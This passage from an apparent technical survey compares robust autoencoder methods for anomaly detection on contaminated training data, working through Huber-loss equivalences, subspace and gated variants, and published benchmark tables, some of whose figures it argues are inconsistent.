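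Even λ = 0.00065 is implausibly small for the published algorithm. Under the row-wise rule, an image counts as normal only if the length of its residual is at most λ. For an image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, this limits the typical error to about 0.00002 per pixel, far less than one would expect from an autoencoder that compresses images to 200 numbers. The published rule would therefore flag almost every image, and F1 would be close to 0.10. The code that produced the result must have scaled λ or the residuals differently.

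The project's GitHub page supports this explanation. According to the page, a "wrong part" of the row-wise shrinkage function was deleted in April 2018, and the code for repeating the paper's experiments needs different values of λ from the main implementation. Anyone who applies the method to a new dataset therefore has to find λ from scratch, and the only procedure the paper demonstrates for this uses the true labels.

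## The robust convolutional autoencoder and its link to robust losses

In the same year as the robust deep autoencoder, Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla (2017), in *Robust, Deep and Inductive Anomaly Detection*, published a closely related method, the robust convolutional autoencoder. It also starts from robust PCA, but its objective has no constraint:

minimise ‖X − (X̂(θ) + N)‖² + (μ/2) Ω(θ) + λ‖N‖₁

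Here θ stands for the network's weights and X̂(θ) for its reconstruction of the data X. The noise matrix N has one entry per reading and plays the same role as S in the robust deep autoencoder. Ω(θ) penalises large weights, and μ sets how strongly. X̂ + N need not equal X, so small errors can remain. The network used for images is convolutional, meaning that it slides small filters across them, but the objective works with any autoencoder.

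Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold N fixed and train the network to output X − N.
2. Hold the network fixed, compute each reading's residual r = x − x̂, and apply the entry-wise shrinkage step to it, with λ/2 in place of λ. The result is the new entry of N.

With λ = 1, a residual of 2 puts 1.5 into N, so the network's target for that reading is 0.5 from its current reconstruction instead of 2.

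### Minimising over N leaves the Huber loss

A short calculation eliminates N. For a fixed network, a reading with residual r and noise entry n adds (r − n)² + λ|n| to the objective, and step 2 picks the n that minimizes this sum.

- If |r| is at most λ/2, the best n is 0 and the reading costs r².
- If |r| is larger, the best n leaves λ/2 of the residual unexplained, and the reading costs (λ/2)² + λ(|r| − λ/2) = λ|r| − λ²/4.

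This is the Huber loss, named after the same Peter Huber as the contamination mixture. It equals squared error for small residuals and grows linearly for large ones. With λ = 1, a residual of 2 adds 1.75 to the loss instead of 4, and a residual of 10 adds 9.75 instead of 100. The robust convolutional autoencoder is therefore an ordinary autoencoder with a different training loss.

Statisticians had already proved this equivalence for simpler models. Mateos and Giannakis (2011), in *Robust PCA as Bilinear Decomposition with Outlier-Sparsity Regularization*, proved it for PCA with a penalty on whole rows, which gives a Huber loss on each sample's distance from the subspace. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, proved a version for linear regression and credited earlier versions. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2013) adds that the Huber fit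 equals an ordinary least-squares fit to the data after subtracting the estimated outlier part. The calculation above also applies to neural networks because it treats the reconstruction as a fixed number.

The equivalence means that a change to the loss function removes the need to store N, which would have about 31 million entries for the seven normal days of the SWaT log. It also gives λ a meaning, since λ/2 is the residual above which a reading no longer counts as ordinary noise.

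The objective also behaves better than that of the robust deep autoencoder. The shrinkage step minimises it exactly over N, so it can never raise it. If the network step doesn't raise it either, the objective must converge, though possibly to the value of a bad solution.

### Scoring new records

The anomaly score of a new record is its squared reconstruction error, as in an ordinary autoencoder. The score does not use N, because the entries of N belong to the training records. Chalapathy and colleagues contrast this with robust PCA, which estimates a clean value for every entry of the training matrix and so gives no direct output for a new record.

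They go further and call such predictions impossible with robust PCA, which is too strong. The low-rank part L defines a subspace, and a user could score a new record by its distance from it. In the valve-and-flow plant, robust PCA recovered the line with slope 2, so any later record can be scored by its distance from that line. The autoencoder's advantages are that it can learn curved patterns and that it yields a scoring function without this extra step.

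### A cleaned target but a raw input

The robust deep autoencoder cleans both the network's input and its target. In the objective above, N changes only the target, so the encoder still receives the raw record. Zhou and Paffenroth criticise autoencoders with robust reconstruction losses because corrupted data still reach the hidden layer and can degrade the code. In later experiments with robust subspaces, a robust reconstruction loss alone also did not help.

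Suppose the valve-and-flow plant has a second flow sensor, so a normal record is (v, 2v, 2v), and the encoder computes its one-number code as a quarter of the sum of the two flow readings. The network rebuilds (1, 2, 2) perfectly. If a spike in the first flow sensor changes the record to (1, 52, 2), the code becomes 13.5 and the network rebuilds the record as (13.5, 27, 27). The Huber loss does not stop the spike from distorting the other rebuilt values in the record.

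Over many records, however, training with this loss can lead the encoder to avoid the faulty sensor. On the spiked record, the absolute errors sum to 62.5 with this encoder and 50 with one that takes the code from the healthy flow sensor alone. The squared errors sum to about 1,406 and 2,500, so ordinary training, which uses squared error, would favour the encoder that uses the faulty sensor. Training on raw inputs also matches later use, because new records arrive uncleaned.

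The paper is not entirely consistent about the autoencoder's input. In its formula, the encoder takes the raw data X, but its description of step 1 calls the task equivalent to training a standard autoencoder on X − N, which would subtract N from the input too. The reconstruction would then depend on N, and the Huber equivalence would no longer be exact.

### The two-axis example with absolute distance

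In the two-axis example, with normal samples at distance 1 and anomalies at distance 5, squared error turns the line to the anomalies' axis once ε passes 1/26, or about 3.8%. If training minimises the plain distance to the line instead, the average loss at angle θ from the normal axis is

(1 − ε) sin θ + 5ε cos θ

This curve bulges upwards between 0° and 90°, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. The loss is 5ε on the normal axis and 1 − ε on the anomalies' axis. The two losses are equal at ε = 1/6, so the line now tolerates about 16.7% contamination.

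The plain distance is the limit of the Huber loss as λ shrinks towards zero (apart from a constant factor). For larger λ, applying the Huber loss to each sample's distance gives tipping points in between:

| λ | Squared error applies up to a distance of | Line switches at ε = |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 5.9% |
| 10 or more | 5 or more | 3.8% |

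The last row is blind training, because no sample is far enough from the line for the straight part of the loss to apply. A very small λ causes a different problem by shrinking the reconstruction term relative to the penalty on weights, and in the limit the total loss is lowest when all the weights are zero.

The robust loss also makes the result depend on where training starts. With squared error, the line has only one place to settle at any given ε, while with plain distance it can settle on either the normal axis or the anomaly axis. At 10% contamination, the normal axis gives the lower loss, but a line that starts more than about 61° away from it turns to the anomaly axis and stays there.

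### A bounded pull is not zero pull

During training, each reading pulls its reconstruction towards its own value with a strength equal to the slope of the loss. For squared error, that slope is 2r, so a reading ten times as far from its reconstruction pulls ten times as hard. For the Huber loss, the slope never exceeds λ, a property statisticians call bounded influence.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows the benefit of robust losses in the usual example of fitting a straight line to points with a few outliers. Squared error tilts the line towards the outliers, while the absolute and Huber losses give nearly identical lines that the outliers barely move. The Huber loss is also smooth at zero, where the absolute loss has a corner.

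But the cap applies to each reading separately, so the pulls still add up. With λ = 1, one anomalous reading beyond the threshold pulls as hard as ten normal readings with residuals of 0.05. Normal readings that the network already reconstructs well hardly pull at all, so a few hundred copies of the same attack can outweigh a much larger number of normal readings. Mateos and Giannakis note that the loss down-weights the flagged points but does not discard them.

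How far away the anomalies are still matters when the loss is the plain distance. In the two-axis example, the tipping point is 1/(1 + r) for anomalies at distance r, which is 9% at distance 10 and 1% at distance 99. The loss limits how strongly a sample pulls on its reconstruction, but turning the line by a small angle moves the reconstruction of a distant point a long way, so a distant anomaly still has a large effect on the line.

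She and Owen tried the method equivalent to the Huber loss on a standard test case of 75 points. Ten are outliers with extreme inputs, and four are legitimate points whose inputs are also extreme. The method flagged the four legitimate points and missed all ten outliers. Changing λ did not help, since at every value the method was sure to flag the legitimate points and very likely to miss the outliers. She and Owen give the method's breakdown point as zero, which means that even a tiny share of badly placed points can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

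*Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (2024) found a related pattern in simulations, where the same kind of penalty worked well when the outliers were independent of the regression inputs but gave strongly biased slopes when the two were correlated. An autoencoder faces the less favourable case by design, because its input and target are the same record, so any error appears in both.

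A stronger remedy is hard thresholding, which removes the whole residual of a flagged point instead of leaving λ/2 of it, so the point no longer affects the fit. On She and Owen's 75 points, this change was enough to find exactly the ten outliers. Mateos and Giannakis link the same idea to least trimmed squares, an older method that fits the model only to the samples with the smallest errors.

In the two-axis example, hard thresholding amounts to capping each squared distance at 1. The normal axis then has the lower loss for any ε below 50%, however far away the anomalies are. But the result again depends on where training starts. At 5% contamination, a line that starts more than about 78° from the normal axis moves to the anomalies' axis. Blind training at 5% ends on that axis, so it would be a poor way to choose the starting line. For this reason, She and Owen start nearly all their methods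 from a preliminary robust fit.

No loss of this kind helps with anomalies that the model fits well. Mateos and Giannakis applied their row-wise method to a personality questionnaire with 44 items and 437 respondents. People who seemed to answer at random stood out even at large values of λ. One respondent who gave every item the middle rating stood out only when λ was quite small, because a constant row is easy to compress. A stuck sensor or a steady, repetitive attack could go undetected for the same reason.

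### Digits, dogs and cats

Chalapathy and colleagues tested the method on two labelled tasks. One mixes 220 handwritten "1"s from USPS, a collection of digits, with 11 "7"s (4.8% contamination). The other mixes 5,000 small photographs of dogs from CIFAR-10 with 50 of cats (1% contamination). Both tasks use transductive scoring, and the scores are averages over 20 random draws of the data.

| Method | USPS, AUROC | USPS, average precision | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, share of cats in the top ten | CIFAR-10, average precision as published |
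|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust convolutional autoencoder | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.626 | 0.872 | 0.993 |
| Same network without N | 0.971 | 0.700 | 0.619 | 0.000 | 0.901 |
| Fully connected autoencoder | 0.993 | 0.853 | 0.526 | 0.200 | 0.934 |
| Robust PCA | 0.994 | 0.789 | 0.521 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

The relevant comparison for robustness is with the same network without N, which the study of the robust deep autoencoder did not include. On USPS, N raises average precision from 0.700 to 0.961. This is a large gain, but it was measured on one pair of digits with 11 anomalies, and every method in the table already ranks the "7"s well. The choice of network matters too, since the fully connected autoencoder, which has no protection against anomalies, also beats the convolutional one without N by a wide margin.

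On CIFAR-10, AUROC rises only from 0.619 to 0.626, and the standard error of the second figure is 0.006. However, almost nine of the ten highest-scoring images are cats, up from none. This could happen if the robust network ranks about nine cats near the very top and does little better than chance on the other 41. That would be useful to an engineer who can inspect only ten alarms, but not to one who needs to clean the whole training set.

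The published average precision of 0.993 on CIFAR-10 cannot be right if cats are the positive class, because it would require almost every cat to outrank almost every dog. An AUROC of 0.626 means that the average cat scores lower than about 1,870 of the 5,000 dogs. The highest average precision possible with that AUROC is only about 0.62, which is reached by ranking 31 cats at the very top and nearly all the others at the very bottom.

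Neither choice of positive class explains all the average precision figures for CIFAR-10. If dogs are the positive class, chance level is 5,000/5,050, or 0.990, so 0.993 would be barely better than random, which fits the AUROC. But with only 50 cats in the data, average precision for dogs cannot fall below about 0.954, even if every cat is ranked first, and the table gives 0.901 for the network without N. Robust PCA's 0.004 is too low even if cats are the positive class, since ranking them all last would still give 0.005. These are inferences from the published table, not corrections by Chalapathy and colleagues, but they are reason enough to ignore the CIFAR-10 column for average precision.

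To test the method on new data, Chalapathy and colleagues trained on 5,000 dogs and then scored 500 other dogs and 50 cats. The robust network reached an AUROC of 0.558, against 0.471 without N and about 0.50 for both a fully connected autoencoder and PCA. The training set held no cats, so this test had no contamination and the gain from N must have another source, perhaps unusual dog photographs such as those with people in them. The test shows that the method can score new records, but not that it scores them well after training on contaminated ones, as a plant with an unaudited archive would need.

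It is also unclear how λ was chosen. Chalapathy and colleagues searched values between 0 and 100, and they describe tuning the network's design for the smallest reconstruction error. λ cannot sensibly be chosen this way, because ordinary squared-error training gives the smallest squared error. If pixel values and reconstructions lie between 0 and 1, no residual exceeds 1, so every λ of 2 or more, which is almost the whole search range, leaves N empty and gives an ordinary autoencoder.

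Mateos and Giannakis suggest more principled ways to choose λ for PCA. One is to fit the model over a grid of λ values and keep the values that flag the expected number of outliers. Another is to pick the λ whose unflagged residuals match a known level of sensor noise. Plant operators are more likely to know the noise level of their sensors than the number of attacks in their archive.

### A loss that learns what contamination looks like

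The Huber loss treats all large residuals alike. Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, instead train a network to model the contamination itself. They build on earlier work, including a 2025 method for screening supernova data, that assumed a fixed, uniform distribution for bad observations. Their method is for supervised learning, where the network predicts a target y, such as a class label, from an input x. The loss for one sample is

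−log[ (1 − π(x)) p(y|x) + π(x) q(y|x) ]

where p is the ordinary prediction, q is a learned distribution of corrupted targets, and π(x) is the learned probability that a sample with input x is corrupted. One network with three outputs learns all of them together, without being told which samples are bad. After training, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular sample is corrupted: π(x)q(y|x) divided by the whole expression in brackets.

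A sample's pull on the ordinary prediction is its usual pull multiplied by the probability that the sample is clean. The table compares this with the other losses for a single reading. The mixture values use a normal distribution with variance 1 for clean errors, π = 0.05 and a constant q of 0.1, with the loss doubled so that it matches squared error for small residuals.

| Residual | Squared error | Huber, λ = 2 | Hard thresholding at 2 | Mixture |
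|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.003 |

With the mixture, a doubtful reading has considerable influence on the fit, but an implausible one has almost none. Like hard thresholding, the mixture can therefore keep the network stuck in a poor early fit, because whatever the network fits early is treated as clean.

Leeney and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, using features from a pretrained image network. In one setting they redrew a share of all labels at random, and in the other they changed a share of the labels in four classes to a fixed wrong class, for example from cat to dog. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images, averaged over five runs. Generalised cross-entropy is another robust loss for classification.

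| Training labels | Ordinary cross-entropy | Huber | Generalised cross-entropy | Mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% redrawn at random | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.852 |
| 60% redrawn at random | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.843 | 0.834 |
| 40% flipped in four classes | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.802 | 0.814 |
| 60% flipped in four classes | 0.636 | 0.608 | 0.587 | 0.642 |

With random errors, the learned model of contamination has no advantage over the simpler losses. With systematic flips, it outperforms them, and the Huber version is hardly better than ordinary training at 40% and worse at 60%. As in the two-axis example, bounded influence is least effective against errors that repeat. At 40%, the learned q identified the direction of all four flips, though π missed one of the affected classes.

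The experiments contain wrong labels but no hidden anomalies, and the loss does not transfer directly to an autoencoder. Leeney and colleagues rely on q having to spread its probability over many possible targets, which penalizes explaining a sample as contamination. In an autoencoder the target y is the input x itself, so a flexible q could avoid this penalty by copying its input and assigning a very high density to every record, normal or not. Adapting the loss to the plant's log would require keeping q fixed, as in the older methods, or restricting it at least as tightly as the autoencoder's own code.

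## Restricting the latent code: robust subspaces and priors

A robust loss limits an anomaly's influence on an autoencoder's training, but the network can still learn to encode it. Another family of methods restricts the codes themselves. If the decoder only receives codes from a region that normal data fill, it can reconstruct normal samples well, but anomalies keep a large reconstruction error even if they were in the training set. That region is hard to locate when nobody knows which training samples are normal.

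### The robust subspace layer

In *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Lai, Zou and Lerman (2019) put a linear layer between the encoder and the decoder. The encoder turns a sample x into a code z of D numbers (128 for text), and the layer multiplies z by a d × D matrix A to give a shorter code z̃ = Az, with d = 10 in the main experiments. The decoder receives only z̃, rescaled to length 1. The method assumes that a good encoder flattens any curved surface on which the normal samples lie, so that normal codes lie near a d-dimensional subspace and most anomalous codes lie away from it.

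Training uses three losses:

- The reconstruction loss, Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̃ᵢ‖, is the total distance between samples and their rebuilt versions.
- The subspace loss, Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − AᵀAzᵢ‖, is the total distance between the long codes and the subspace.
- The orthogonality loss, ‖AAᵀ − I‖², keeps the rows of A perpendicular and of length 1, so that AᵀA really is a projection onto a subspace.

With D = 2, d = 1 and A = (1, 0), the code (3, 4) is reduced to 3. Its projection is (3, 0), a distance of 4 away, so the code adds 4 to the subspace loss.

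For each batch, the algorithm takes up to three separate gradient steps:

1. It lowers the reconstruction loss by updating the encoder, A and the decoder.
2. It lowers the subspace loss by updating A alone.
3. It lowers the orthogonality loss by updating A alone.

This means the user does not have to choose weights for the three losses, although the learning rate still affects their balance. After training, a sample is classified as anomalous if its reconstruction is not similar enough to the original.

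### Whole samples, and an exponent of 1

The layer is named after robust subspace recovery, the statistical problem of finding the subspace that contains the good samples when other samples are entirely wrong. Robust PCA usually assumes that the wrong entries are scattered, which is no longer true when an attack changes most of a record. Subspace recovery instead classifies each record as a whole as fitting the subspace or not. This suits a latent code because the encoder mixes all the readings, so one bad reading can change every number in z.

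The subspace loss could raise each distance to some power q. With q = 2 it is the PCA objective, which failed above 3.8% contamination in the two-axis example with anomalies at distance 5. In that example, the limit rises to 16.7% with q = 1 and to about 31% with q = 0.5. Lai and colleagues nevertheless choose q = 1 because smaller exponents can create many local minima where training gets stuck.

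Distant anomalies still have more influence than near ones when q = 1. A standard remedy is to rescale every sample to length 1 before finding the subspace. In the two-axis example, this moves the anomalies from (0, 5) to (0, 1) and raises the limit to 50%, however far away they started. Lai and colleagues tested a linear subspace method on their datasets with and without this rescaling. Rescaling often made the method much more robust, but neither version worked well because the normal data did not lie near a flat subspace. Their network rescales only the ten numbers that leave the layer, so the subspace loss still uses the codes that enter it, which differ in length.

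### Tests with up to 47% anomalies

Lai and colleagues used three image collections (Caltech 101, Fashion-MNIST and Tiny ImageNet) and two text collections (Reuters-21578 news stories and 20 Newsgroups posts). In each experiment, the normal data were 100 to about 1,000 samples from one class, and the anomalies came from the other classes. There were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 anomalies per normal sample, so ε ranged from 9% to 47%. The detectors scored the same data they had trained on, so the results are transductive.

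The subspace autoencoder had the best AUROC and average precision in most settings, with the clearest lead at high contamination. The isolation forest matched it on Fashion-MNIST and on Tiny ImageNet with features from a pretrained network, but did poorly on text. The one-class SVM came closest on text and was generally weaker on images. Lai and colleagues plot these results as curves and give one exact AUROC in the text. On Caltech 101 at 33% contamination, AUROC was only 0.619 when d equaled D (1,152) and the layer no longer shortened the code. Results were stable for values of d up to 30.

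Later comparisons include more figures, and the results are less favourable. Pantin and Marsala (2024), in *A Robust Autoencoder Ensemble-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Text*, trained detectors on a set of documents with 10% contamination and scored separate test documents. They distinguish two kinds of anomaly, those from an unrelated topic and harder ones that share a parent topic with the normal documents, as two branches of science do.

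| Corpus and anomalies | One-class SVM | Subspace autoencoder | With neighbour term | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, unrelated topic | 0.884 | 0.669 | 0.792 | 0.907 |
| 20 Newsgroups, related topic | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.642 | 0.718 |
| Reuters, unrelated topic | 0.851 | 0.768 | 0.829 | 0.926 |
| Reuters, related topic | 0.755 | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.880 |

The last two columns show Pantin and Marsala's own methods. The first adds a loss that keeps each document close to its nearest neighbours in the short code. The second combines 20 such autoencoders, each with 20% to 50% of its connections removed at random, and takes the median of their normalised errors. On these four tasks, the neighbour term adds 0.03 to 0.12 to the AUROC, and the ensemble adds another 0.08 to 0.12.

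The one-class SVM beats the original subspace autoencoder in every row, which conflicts with the earlier ranking on the same two collections. Possible reasons are that Pantin and Marsala used lower contamination than most of the earlier tests, represented the documents with a pretrained language model, evaluated on separate test data and reimplemented the subspace method themselves.

### An absolute loss alone did not help

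In their most informative experiment, an ablation, Lai and colleagues trained the same network, including the matrix A, with only the reconstruction loss, using squared distances in one version and plain distances in another. The two versions performed about equally well, and both were clearly worse than the full method. Because the architecture stays the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the new losses.

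A fourth version minimised a weighted sum of all three losses in a single step. It usually performed between the full method and the plain autoencoders. Its weights came from a few trials on 20 Newsgroups, the dataset on which it matched the full method. When Lai and colleagues tried 64 combinations of weights on each dataset at 33% contamination, the best combinations performed comparably to the three-step algorithm. Separate steps are therefore useful mainly because they avoid tuning these weights, which matters when there are no labels.

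Lai and colleagues give two reasons why the absolute loss fails. First, minimizing plain distances in a linear autoencoder yields a robust subspace only under restrictive conditions. Rescaling the samples would relax those conditions, but in a nonlinear autoencoder it can distort the curved surface the network has to learn. Second, a sufficiently complex network can fit a surface through every training sample, including the anomalies, so the reconstruction loss reaches zero whatever the exponent.

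The second argument applies to every method that changes only the reconstruction loss. Squared error, absolute error and the Huber loss used by the robust convolutional autoencoder are all zero at a perfect fit, so the choice of loss can change which samples the network fits first, but fitting every sample remains optimal. Lai and colleagues also tested the robust convolutional autoencoder and found it uncompetitive on all five datasets, which they attributed to its assumption that wrong entries are scattered. Its large gain on handwritten digits is consistent with this result, because contamination there was only 4.8%. A robust loss may help when anomalies are few and the network cannot fit them all.

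The capacity argument also applies to the subspace layer. Ten numbers can give each of 190 images its own code, and a flexible decoder could in principle memorise the image that belongs to each code. Lai and colleagues expect the decoder to reconstruct anomalies badly when their codes fall inside the subspace, but they don't prove this and list theoretical guarantees as future work.

### Gates that shut samples out

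A method from 2021 avoids the perfect fit by letting training drop samples. Lindenbaum, Aizenbud and Kluger (2021), in *Probabilistic Robust Autoencoders for Outlier Detection*, give every training sample a gate bᵢ, which is 1 if the sample counts and 0 if it does not, and minimise

Σᵢ bᵢ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² − λ Σᵢ bᵢ

The second term lowers the objective for each sample the network includes. For a fixed network, the objective is smallest when the gate is open for samples whose squared error is below λ and closed for the rest. Apart from a constant, the objective is therefore the ordinary squared error with each sample's contribution capped at λ. This is hard thresholding again, applied to whole samples.

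Gradient descent cannot train a gate that can only be 0 or 1, so Lindenbaum and colleagues replace the gate with a random value. They add Gaussian noise to a trainable number μᵢ for each sample and clip the result to between 0 and 1. In the simpler of their two versions, μᵢ rises while the sample's squared error is below λ and falls while it is above. The final μᵢ is the anomaly score, and low values mark anomalies. New samples have no gate, so their score is the reconstruction error.

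They prove that the simpler version has the same best solution as the original problem, provided that this solution is unique and clearly better than the alternatives. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find it. Updates to μᵢ shrink once the gate is firmly open or closed, so a sample that the network excludes early may stay excluded.

λ can be chosen without labels, which improves on the procedure for the robust deep autoencoder. An anomaly that the network cannot reconstruct at all has a squared error about equal to its squared length, so λ should be below the average squared length of the samples. This rule assumes that samples have similar lengths. On real datasets, Lindenbaum and colleagues used λ = 1 and a one-dimensional code.

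Their transductive comparison covers 13 datasets with 0.17% to 9.6% anomalies and includes the subspace autoencoder and the row-wise robust deep autoencoder. The table shows the median AUROC over ten runs.

| Dataset | Isolation forest | Robust deep autoencoder | Subspace autoencoder | Gated autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardio, 9.6% anomalies | 0.922 | 0.881 | 0.694 | 0.939 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5.6% | 0.918 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.940 |
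| MNIST, 5.2% | 0.834 | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Shuttle, 7.1% | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.823 | 0.990 |
| Mean of all 13 | 0.918 | 0.841 | 0.790 | 0.931 |

The means come from the 13 separate results. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly, at 0.787 for the subspace autoencoder and 0.935 for the gated one. With either set of averages, the gated autoencoder's lead over the isolation forest is small. The subspace autoencoder is worse than the isolation forest on 11 of the 13 datasets. Contamination in these datasets is mostly below the lowest level that Lai and colleagues tested, so the subspace layer may help only when anomalies are much more common.

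A test on simulated data shows how much the gates depend on anomalies being scattered. The normal points lay in a 10-dimensional subspace of a 200-dimensional space, and the anomalies were random points. Even when 99% of the points were anomalies, the method found exactly the normal ones in seven of ten runs. Random points share no pattern that a short code could use, so the small structured group was the easiest to encode. Repeated copies of one attack would also be easy to encode, because they share a pattern.

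### A prior on the codes

Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, control the overall distribution of the codes. An adversarial autoencoder adds a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from a chosen distribution, the prior. The encoder trains against the discriminator until the two are hard to tell apart. Beggel and colleagues use two-dimensional codes and a standard Gaussian prior, so codes near the origin are likely and distant ones are unlikely. They classify a sample as anomalous if its code is too unlikely or its reconstruction error is too large.

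The two signals complement each other. In a test that used clean images of T-shirts for training and pullovers as anomalies, each signal alone reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.72, and together they reached 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of anomalies detected and the share of normal samples accepted, so random guessing scores 0.5.

With contaminated data, the prior gives less protection than this suggests. The discriminator compares the prior with the codes of all training samples, and nothing in the loss assigns the edge of the cloud to the anomalies. If the codes matched the prior perfectly, 10% of them would lie more than 2.15 from the origin, whichever samples they belonged to. Beggel and colleagues acknowledge that a tight cluster of anomalies may get a higher likelihood than normal samples near the edge. They therefore add a procedure that changes the training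 set:

1. Train the adversarial autoencoder on all samples for 500 epochs.
2. Fit a one-class SVM to the codes, with ν = 0.02, and give the samples outside its boundary a weight of zero. Train for 100 epochs on the rest, and repeat this step ten times.
3. Train again, giving a negative weight to the flagged samples with the largest reconstruction errors (the top 20%), so that the network learns to rebuild them badly.

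If each round flags 2% of the remaining samples, ten rounds remove about 18% of the training set. Many of the removed samples are normal, so the last step selects only the fifth with the highest reconstruction error.

| Normal and anomalous class | Contamination | Plain autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0, digit 2 | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
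| Digit 0, digit 2 | 1% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| T-shirt, boot | 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| T-shirt, boot | 1% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| T-shirt, pullover | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| T-shirt, pullover | 1% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These figures are balanced accuracies on new images of the class that contaminated the training set. The plain autoencoder does no better with about six hidden anomalies than with about 60, so contamination is probably not the main reason for its poor results. It also had a much longer code (32 numbers) than the adversarial autoencoder and trained for several thousand epochs rather than 1,000. The clearest evidence of robustness comes from 5% contamination. At that level, the adversarial autoencoder without refinement had no advantage on the clothing images, and refinement improved its balanced accuracy by more than 20%. The prior mainly provides a space in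 which a one-class SVM can find suspected anomalies, and most of the robustness comes from removing them.

The thresholds would be impractical for a plant. They are set at the 90th percentile of the training errors and the 10th percentile of the likelihoods, so together they flag between 10% and 20% of the training set. At one record per second, that is 8,640 to 17,280 flagged records a day.

### Pulling the codes towards a centre

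Nkashama and colleagues propose a simpler restriction in their study of network traffic. They add a penalty to the autoencoder's loss,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²

where c is a centre that the network learns along with its weights. The aim is for normal codes to cluster densely around c and for anomalies to spread out. They also add the penalty to DUAD, one of the existing detectors in their comparison.

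| Detector | KDDCUP, F1 at 0% → 12% | NSL-KDD, 0% → 12% | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 0% → 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with centre | 0.947 → 0.933 | 0.924 → 0.918 | 0.630 → 0.420 |
| DUAD with centre | 0.976 → 0.910 | 0.924 → 0.915 | 0.675 → 0.437 |

At 12% contamination, the plain autoencoder had fallen to 0.699, 0.813 and 0.234, so the penalty helps it a lot on all three datasets. For DUAD, the gain is large only on NSL-KDD. On the other two datasets, its scores with and without a centre differ by at most 0.004 at 12% contamination.

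The two-axis example suggests that the penalty works for some reason other than keeping anomalies from influencing the network. Suppose a linear autoencoder has a one-number code that its decoder cannot rescale. If a sample x has position p along the fitted line, its lowest possible loss is ‖x‖² − p²/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty weight. The best line therefore maximizes the sum of p² over the samples, which makes it the PCA line for every λ. The penalty does not stop this line from turning to the anomalies' axis above 3.8% contamination.

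The penalty does change the scores, because the network now rebuilds a sample x on the line as x/(1 + λ). Samples far from the centre therefore have large errors even if they fit the learned pattern. In the valve-and-flow plant with λ = 0.1, the record (30, 60), which a plain autoencoder rebuilds perfectly, has a squared error of about 37, against 0.04 for (1, 2). Even after the line has turned to the anomalies' axis, anomalies at distance 5 score higher than the normal samples if λ is above 0.25. The larger λ is, the closer the score comes to the plain distance from the centre.

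The protection may disappear if the decoder can rescale the code. The encoder can then shrink all the codes towards c while the decoder enlarges them, which removes the penalty without changing any reconstruction. The method therefore needs a limit on the decoder's weights or on training time. Nkashama and colleagues also report that a learned centre works better than the mean of the codes. For any fixed set of codes, however, the mean minimises the penalty, so the difference must come from how the two versions behave during training.

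### Robust variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder gives each sample a probability distribution over codes. Its loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for the difference between this distribution and a prior, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the training data is contaminated, the model also learns the distribution of the anomalies.

*Novelty Detection via Robust Variational Autoencoding* (Lai, Zou and Lerman, 2020) models the code as a mixture of two Gaussians, one for normal data and one for anomalies. The normal component has a weight of 5/6 and spreads mainly in one direction, while the anomalous component can spread in two. The decoder uses only the normal component when it scores new data. The method also replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution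 into another.

They prove in a simplified setting that this change matters. Suppose the prior has mean 0, the two components have the same spread as the prior, and their means must lie 6 apart. The Wasserstein distance puts the normal component's mean at 0 and the anomalous component's at 6. KL puts them at −1 and 5, so the anomalies displace the normal component. This happens because the KL penalty grows with the square of the distance between means, while the Wasserstein penalty grows linearly. The proof leaves out the encoder and decoder, and every training sample has the same mixture weights, so the model does not assign individual samples to the anomalous component.

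The team trained on data with 10% to 50% anomalies and scored new samples, which the earlier subspace experiments had not done. The method performed best on network traffic, chest X-rays and Caltech 101, and slightly worse than an energy-based detector on Reuters. Replacing any of its five new parts with a standard one worsened its results on the two datasets used for this comparison.

Other variants change the reconstruction term. Akrami and Joshi (2019), in *Robust Variational Autoencoder*, build their loss on the β-divergence, which reduces the influence of samples that are improbable under the model. With Gaussian errors of variance 1, the influence of a sample whose residual has length r is multiplied by exp(−βr²/2). For β = 0.1, this factor is 0.95 at length 1, 0.29 at length 5 and 0.007 at length 10. Residuals get longer as the number of channels grows, so data with many channels need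 a smaller β. At β = 0.1, a normal record with 44 channels and a typical error of 1 in each would have a factor of only 0.11. Akrami, Aydore and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Variational Autoencoder for Tabular Data with β Divergence*, extended the method to tables that mix categories and numbers, and tested it on network traffic.

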